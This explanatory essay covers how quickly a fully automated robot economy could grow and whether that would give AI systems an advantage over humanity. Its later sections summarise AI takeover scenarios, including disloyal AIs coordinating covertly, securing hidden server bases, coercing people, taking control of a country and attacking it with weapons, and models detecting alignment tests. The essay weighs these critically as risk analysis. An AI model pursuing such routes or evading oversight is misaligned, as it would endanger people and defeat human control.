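An automated economy could use aluminium instead of copper for much of its wiring. Aluminium conducts 61 per cent as well as copper of the same thickness, but an aluminium cable with the same capacity weighs half as much. Aluminium is also extremely common, and iron is plentiful too. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output in Binder's automated economy, so it could become several times as expensive without slowing growth much.

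Robots need some rarer elements. The strong magnets in electric motors often contain dysprosium, which occurs mixed with other rare earths. To get enough of it, miners might have to process 50 to 100 times its weight in material that few people want. Motors can use ferrite magnets instead, but those store about a tenth as much magnetic energy. As with NASA's lunar factory, a design that needs fewer rare elements would be easier to replicate.

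Oil is the one resource that would run short. People have already used about half of the world's extractable oil, and roughly 1,500 billion barrels remain. Building enough industry to double the world economy with today's methods might take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel used during the expansion. Growing the economy to five times today's size would take at least 2,500 billion.

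Gas and coal would last much longer, but burning them on this scale would do enormous damage to the climate. According to Binder, an economy that switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double at today's costs. Solar equipment now takes about 1.6 years to generate the electricity used in expanding the supply, including the electricity used by every supplier. Power would therefore slow an automated economy's growth more than ore would, but neither would prevent it.

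### Customers and governments

Even if machines made everything, output would have to grow well beyond today's level before people had as much as they wanted. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. An economy that reinvested half its output and gave the other half to people would still double every 20 months, as would the supply of goods to people.

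Beyond that, growth would need a purpose other than ordinary consumption. Companies and countries might keep expanding to stay ahead of each other, and a military rivalry could absorb almost any amount of machinery. Without such a motive, growth could slow long before the machines reached a physical limit. The calculation of how fast an economy could expand assumes that its owners want it to.

Governments could also prevent the expansion by refusing permits or banning the robots. Binder doubts that they could do so for long, because the profits would be enormous and factories would move to the nearest state or country that allowed them. This probably underestimates governments, since the export controls on China's chip industry have shown that a few countries acting together can hold an industry back for years. But they would have to keep co-operating even though each could gain by breaking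 the agreement.

### Tasks that resist automation

All of these growth rates assume that AI and robots can do every job the machine-building industries need, which nobody has shown. Binder says that current systems are not close to AGI and that he has tried and failed to automate his own job. Input-output tables show how fast an automated economy would grow, but they give no evidence that anyone could automate it.

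Economists have studied what happens if automation stops short. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a chain of tasks that is only as strong as its weakest links. If one task can hardly make up for another, unlimited amounts of some tasks add little while the others stay as they are. Suppose machines take over tasks that account for a share *s* of total costs and become infinitely good at them. Output then rises by a factor of

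(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which means that tasks are poor substitutes for each other. On their rough assumption that intellectual work accounts for a third of the economy, infinitely productive AI doing all of it would raise output by less than a fifth. This is a good reason to think that an AI without machines would have a limited effect on production, however well it thought.

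If machines took over 95 per cent of all tasks, output would rise by a factor of 20^0.43, or about 3.6. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improved at the remaining 5 per cent. Binder considers the same case and concludes that production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

The two answers differ mainly because of what happens to the workers whose tasks are automated. The 3.6-fold figure is based on only the people who already do the remaining tasks. If everyone freed by automation moved into those tasks and did them equally well, 20 times as many people would be doing that work, and the formula would give 72 times the original output. Binder's 20-fold figure is therefore cautious if people can change jobs easily, and far too high if they can't. An accountant could probably learn to fit cables inside a machine within months, but not to repair a lithography system.

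Which tasks are left to people also matters. Jones and Tonetti's examples include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten and playing professional sport. A self-reproducing industry can do without all of these. Another of their examples, rewiring a renovated building, is closer to the work that would hold such an industry back, because robots still struggle with cables and tight fits, and every new factory has many of them.

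Binder expects that somebody would have automated the last tasks by the time production had grown 20-fold. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not accelerate much until the vast majority of the weak links are gone, so the large gains would come later. Both think growth could become explosive once people were no longer needed, but they disagree about how long it would take to automate the last tasks.

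In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the delay, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy instead improves as fast as the computer industry has, and machines eventually take over every task, growth becomes explosive around 2060. These results are preliminary and depend on past automation rates that the economists got by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". The simulations also project AI's progress from decades of ordinary machinery and software. AI has recently advanced in mathematics much faster than that history would have led people to expect, but its progress in fitting a puzzle piece into a slot has been less impressive.

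The formula for partial closure gives a similar 20-fold limit when people supply an industry with one part in 20. Machines could then do far more physical work than people do now, even without full closure.

### From years to days

Growth could speed up as robots became cheaper to make. If each robot took half as much work to build, the same factories could produce twice as many. In most industries for which Davidson and Hadshar found data, costs halved after production had doubled between one and ten times, and they expect robot costs to halve after one to five doublings. If it takes three doublings and the first lasts a year, each later doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the one before, and a thousandfold increase takes about 4.4 years instead of the ten it would take at constant cost. This estimate leaves out construction delays, which would matter more as growth got faster.

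Davidson and Hadshar expect the last stage to be nanotechnology. Very small machines can work faster because their parts travel shorter distances. They also have more surface for their weight, so they can take in materials more quickly. Some bacteria double their numbers within hours, but Davidson and Hadshar think bacteria may be too simple a model for machines that have to rebuild a whole economy, so they look at animals with brains. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. They therefore suggest that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

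The comparison with flies and rats shows that matter can organise itself that quickly, but it is weak evidence about industry. These animals eat food that other organisms have already made, so their closure is low. They also build their bodies from soft materials at body temperature and can't produce steel, power lines or computer chips.

Davidson and Hadshar also extrapolate from falling costs. They calculate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10¹⁴ humanoid robots, a billion times as many as people have built so far. If costs kept falling at the usual rates until that many existed, the doubling time would drop to a few days in their cautious case and a few hours in their middle one. In their most optimistic case it would be less than a second, which is absurdly short for machines that have to be built and moved. The middle estimate comes from the same extrapolation,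 so it also deserves little trust.

Energy provides a firmer limit. Binder sketched a solar power system with very thin panels that would last only a year, batteries, and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line. It could generate enough energy in about ten days to build another like it. When the factories and the time they take to build are included, the energy supply could double about every 16 days. The design uses a type of layered solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and it does not cover how fast robots or chips could multiply. Nanotechnology would not remove the need to store power overnight or send it across a country, although machines that used power where they collected it might be able to double in several days.

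Anissimov considered such machinery too speculative and based his argument on robots instead. If ordinary factories doubled in size every year, they would be a thousand times larger in a decade, so the claim that machines could outproduce people does not depend on faster growth.

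## Would more thought and more machines give AI an advantage over humanity?

An AI that could think and build more than all people combined would not necessarily have an advantage over them. The extra thinking might achieve little, or people might have equally capable AIs on their side. The AI might still need people to supply electricity and spare parts, and it might never try to compete with them.

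### How far does extra intelligence go?

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei suggests five factors that could limit what intelligence achieves, just as a shortage of planes limits what an air force gains by hiring more pilots.

| Limit | Example | What more intelligence might do about it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take a minimum time | Find laboratory methods that replace some animal experiments |
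| Missing data | Physicists lack the results they need to choose between theories | Build a bigger particle accelerator sooner |
| Unpredictability | Three bodies orbiting one another | Very little |
| Laws and habits | Rules for clinical trials | Improve the trials, or help create places with simpler rules |
| Physics | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially, which severely limits prediction. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 10 days, and measuring them a million times more accurately extends it by about 20.

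Amodei still expects large gains in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often with many more talented researchers. The same few people often make several of them, and many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. These patterns suggest that biology is short of insight as well as equipment. They are weaker evidence about what minds far beyond the best scientists could do, because the evidence comes only from differences between people.

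Katja Grace of AI Impacts doubts that individual intelligence explains human power. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average person today, who can order drinks from across the ocean. The modern person benefits from discoveries that earlier generations passed on and from trade with millions of others. Grace also notes that the Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant John von Neumann's help.

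This is a good objection to the idea that one clever machine could outdo civilisation, but it is weaker against a population of AIs that could supply 100,000 researchers and has already learned from much of what people have written. Grace herself guesses that AIs would be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at co-ordinating.

Most of Amodei's limits also apply to people, so they restrict what an AI could achieve more than they restrict its lead over them. That lead would matter little in activities with no room for improvement, such as noughts and crosses, where a perfect player can't beat a competent one. Grace suggests that parts of ordinary life could be similar, with superb AI prosecutors facing equally good AI defence lawyers.

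### From capability to power

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, or actual influence over the world. They predict that people and organisations will keep most of the control, and that working with AI and controlling it will become a growing part of people's jobs (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish identifies the main disagreement as whether capability leads to power. People who worry about superintelligence think it almost inevitably will, while Narayanan and Kapoor think this depends on institutions.

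Kapoor repeated the point on a Carnegie Endowment podcast, saying that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they can wield power. He also said that current systems were not on track to reach general intelligence, a claim that looks much more doubtful after AI's results in mathematics. But those results also show that capability is different from power, since helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis did not give Claude a factory, a vote or a bank account.

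Institutions could still hand over a lot of power without deciding to. The Stockholm café that let an AI hire its baristas made a minor business decision, and thousands of firms could each make a similar one to save money. Karnofsky, on Cold Takes, expects people to do most of the work of making AIs numerous and influential, because doing so will be profitable.

Whether this is dangerous depends on how well people can supervise the AIs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the problem as a gap:

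gap = consequential capabilities of AI − society's capacity to control AI

The capacity for control includes everything that developers, governments and technical systems can do to understand, monitor, restrict and interrupt AI. The gap between capabilities and control widens whenever capabilities grow faster. Neither has an established unit of measurement, so the formula only helps to organise the question. A widening gap does not prove that control has become inadequate, and a fairly limited AI can be hard to control if enough people use it for important decisions.

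According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, but losing control at one level does not necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. For instance, a shop owner might no longer understand how an AI chooses the stock but still be able to replace the AI.

### People with AI of their own

Comparing an advanced AI with unaided people exaggerates the AI's lead. Grace gives the example of an AI that makes pictures by itself. In 2022 it would have been much faster than a 2015 artist, but perhaps hardly faster than a 2022 artist using an image generator. Working through a tool takes a person extra time, but she thinks the delay matters little for large, one-time decisions.

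In chess, people with AI tools have already lost this protection. A person using a modern chess program can draw against another program only by deferring to their own program on every move. Ajeya Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, defines three stages of automation by what would happen if people or machines were removed from an industry, and uses chess to illustrate the last stage.

| Stage | Test |
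|---|---|
| Adequacy | Without people, the machines still produce something, however little |
| Parity | Losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people |
| Supremacy | Output would rise if the people left |

Farming has not reached adequacy, the stage at which machines could keep the work going without people, because tractors would stand idle if everyone stopped working. Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years later and supremacy within another year. At supremacy, a person working with an AI would achieve less than the AI alone.

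People could still benefit from AIs that no longer needed their help, as long as those AIs did what people asked. Suppose AIs have a share *a* of the world's total capacity, people have the rest, and a fraction *d* of the AIs turn against people. The disloyal AIs have more capacity than everyone else combined when

*a* × *d* > 1/2, or *d* > 1 ÷ (2*a*)

If AIs have 60 per cent of total capacity, more than five in six of them would have to turn against humans to control more than half of it, but if they have 95 per cent, 53 per cent of them would be enough. As AIs take over more of the work, people's own strength matters less, until the outcome depends almost entirely on how many AIs stay loyal. This calculation assumes all capacity is equally useful, but a much smaller group could be dangerous if it controlled weapons or the power grid.

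Doubts about AI's loyalty might slow the handover to it. Grace argues that employers who can't tell how an AI will behave have a reason to choose simpler tools, even if those work less well. But AI companies already let agents write and run much of their code, so this caution doesn't seem strong where the work is profitable and mistakes are easy to undo.

### Rival owners, rival AIs

The world's AIs belong to competing companies and states, which give them different instructions, so they don't form a single side. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had less than a quarter of the AI chips running at the end of 2025. If one company's AI turned against people, it would also have to deal with AIs running on most of the world's other chips.

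Karnofsky replies that rivalry between the owners protects people only if the AIs side with their owners. If AIs everywhere had goals that conflicted with human ones and were willing to co-operate with each other, their combined numbers and resources would matter, regardless of who had built them. He compares this to a revolution, in which people can go from obeying to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to act together.

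Co-operation on that scale would be difficult. The AIs would need compatible goals, a way to communicate without their owners noticing, and reason to trust one another. In the experiment with nine jobs and two servers, even copies of the same model mostly failed to divide the work sensibly. More capable models may co-ordinate better, but co-operation between rival AIs remains one of the least supported assumptions in the case for an AI advantage.

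AI models seem more likely to share a flaw than to conspire. If companies train them by similar methods on similar data, the models could develop the same unwanted tendencies without communicating. They would then cause trouble in many places at once.

### How long would AIs need people?

An AI that got rid of everyone today would soon stop working. AI Impacts points out that people run the power plants and make the replacement parts. The electricity would fail long before the AI's chips wore out, which takes about five to seven years. Making new chips requires a chain of specialised firms whose know-how is partly in their employees' heads. In the Asterisk interview, Cotra guesses that keeping today's AIs running takes tens of millions of people.

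She nevertheless wrote in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI and debated her in the interview, puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Lee's main reason is that machines take much longer to spread than software. Six years earlier he saw Starship's wheeled delivery robots, which carry lunches along pavements. They worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere, but they still haven't. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a good humanoid prototype to 100 million or more cheap, repairable robots. Under the production forecasts described earlier, the expansion could be faster, but only if robots can do most manual work by the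 end of 2027.

He also doubts that AIs would know enough. If everyone in the chip industry vanished but their machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies will train AIs on the workers' unwritten knowledge because automating the work would be profitable. She also expects future AIs to learn unfamiliar jobs as people do, by reading what they can, doing the work badly at first and improving through trial and error.

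Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people a largely automated industry would still need. Cotra thinks a few thousand might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Lee thinks the leftover tasks would be too scattered for so few people. If a robot at a mine in Chile can do 99 per cent of the work, somebody still has to be there for the remaining 1 per cent, and the same goes for sites all over the world. The number matters because an AI could bribe or threaten a few thousand people far more easily than tens of millions. Nobody has yet worked out the number by listing what people and machines do at each step of making and running AI.

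Lee's case is stronger for the next few years, because robots still handle cables and tight fits badly. It is harder to extend over 50 years, since he grants that clever enough AIs would probably find a way.

An AI would need to be self-sufficient to survive without people, but not to rule them. Cotra thinks AIs could take over and stay in control while still depending on people for important physical work. Lee accepts that, in theory, an AI could run a society of people who wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes people would refuse.

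People can also switch machines off, but the threat to do so becomes less credible as people rely on the machines more. If AIs ran most farms, hospitals and power stations, shutting down all the AIs would be a disaster for people as well.

### What an AI could do and what it would want

Grace divides the usual case for an AI catastrophe into three claims: advanced AIs will pursue goals, those goals will be very bad for people, and AIs with such goals will be able to take control. The argument about computing power, robots and factories supports only the third claim, because it shows what an AI could do but not what goals it would have.

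Some writers link an AI's capacity to its motives by arguing that resources help with almost any goal. Grace gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but they would become rivals if there weren't enough energy for both projects.

This reasoning applies best to a system that takes every opportunity to advance its goal, and real AIs may not behave that way. An AI that runs a shop could plan like a good manager without ever considering trying to seize power. Many goals are also short-term. For example, a player trying to win a timed chess game has no reason to use that time gathering money for future games. Taking over the world is also so difficult and risky that it would be a ridiculous way to pursue nearly any human goal.

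But greater capacity makes a takeover easier and less risky, so an AI that would never attempt one today might have more reason to later. Grace concludes that catastrophe is a reasonable concern but sees no reason to think it overwhelmingly likely. Testing can't settle the matter yet, because recent models increasingly detect when they are in an alignment test.

### Karnofsky's takeover by numbers

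Karnofsky supposes that the several hundred million human-level copies in his estimate want to overthrow humanity and will work together. In his scenario, they become part of companies, transport and perhaps armies as their numbers grow. Most behave well until then, since an early revolt would fail.

The AIs would be vulnerable because people could attack or shut down the sites that house most of their servers. They would therefore need at least one secure base for their computers, factories and research. They might persuade or threaten people into renting property for them, or take over a company's servers while appearing to do their normal work. The authorities would find it hard to recognise a base that officially belonged to a person. From such a base, the AIs could build up military equipment or break into other people's computer systems until they could defeat everyone else.

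The scenario shows that an AI wouldn't need superhuman intelligence to threaten civilisation. However, it assumes the hostile motive and the co-operation between rival companies' AIs, which are the hardest parts to justify. People would also have many opportunities to interfere, because the AIs would need money, buildings and human helpers for a long time before they were secure.

José Luis Ricón's Nintil essay *Set Sail For Fail?* considers a single AI instead of a population. The AI thinks about 100 times as fast as a person, remembers everything and plans better, but it has no nanotechnology, can't improve itself much and persuades people no better than a skilled con artist. Ricón concludes that it could still be dangerous. He assumes it has a deliberately destructive goal and no safety measures, so his conclusion is little evidence of how likely that danger is.

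Ricón also stresses that the danger depends on an AI's surroundings. A small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, and one in seventeenth-century London could do little. In modern society, nearly anonymous customers can rent computers, and strangers do business through screens, where an AI can impersonate a person. The odds of an AI winning can therefore change, and he thinks making society more resilient may be easier than making every AI safe.

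### Turchin's robots without nanotechnology

Many accounts of human extinction through AI rely on nanotechnology because it would be quick to build and hard to see. Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to human survival, proposed a scenario without it in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. In his scenario, an AI first takes control of one country, probably in secret and through a human figurehead. It then has robots build more robots there until they can do everything it needs. Finally, it attacks the rest of the world with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drones.

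An AI would need robots only for some outcomes. According to Turchin, an AI without them could destroy humanity and itself, or could rule by forcing people to work for it. To remain in charge of a world without people, it would need machines that could keep the power on and make new chips.

Turchin thinks that building the machines might take about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty, and that the robot industry would have to become comparable in size to the whole world economy. These estimates conflict. A country with 2 per cent of world output would have to grow 50-fold to reach that size, which takes between five and six doublings. Even if its industry doubled every year, the fastest rate with much support, this would take more than five years, and the first doubling would probably be slower.

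An industry of that size would also be hard to hide, since Epoch AI could estimate the computing power of Huawei's Horinger site mainly from satellite images. Turchin recognises this problem and says the AI would be most vulnerable while it was building. Other AIs could use the time to take over countries of their own. Replacing nanotechnology with robots makes the scenario easier to believe in one respect, because robots are more familiar, but it gives people years to notice and respond.

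### Power for the people in charge

An AI that did exactly as its owners asked could still put most people at a disadvantage. Binder notes that military strength depends on industry, and an automated country would need no workers to make weapons and fewer soldiers to use them. A small population would therefore no longer keep a country weak. A country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival if output doubled every year, and about 3.3 times as much if it doubled every 14 months.

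Automation could also change how governments treat their own citizens. Governments have needed people as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given people some power over their rulers. Rulers who get their money from oil can already ignore the public, and Binder warns that full automation could put every state in that position. This outcome is not inevitable, since Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, but Norway had strong democratic institutions before the money arrived.

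This danger requires fewer assumptions than an AI takeover. The AIs don't need to have their own goals or co-operate with their owners' rivals, and they can depend on people as long as those people will work for the owners. Making AIs more obedient would not remove the danger, and could make it worse if only a few people gave the orders. Ricón similarly warns that alignment without a resilient society could lead to undesirable imbalances of power.

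The same machines could build houses and hospitals. Binder thinks that within about a decade of full automation, they could give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American. Whether they did would depend on who controlled them and whether anyone else could still influence how they were used.
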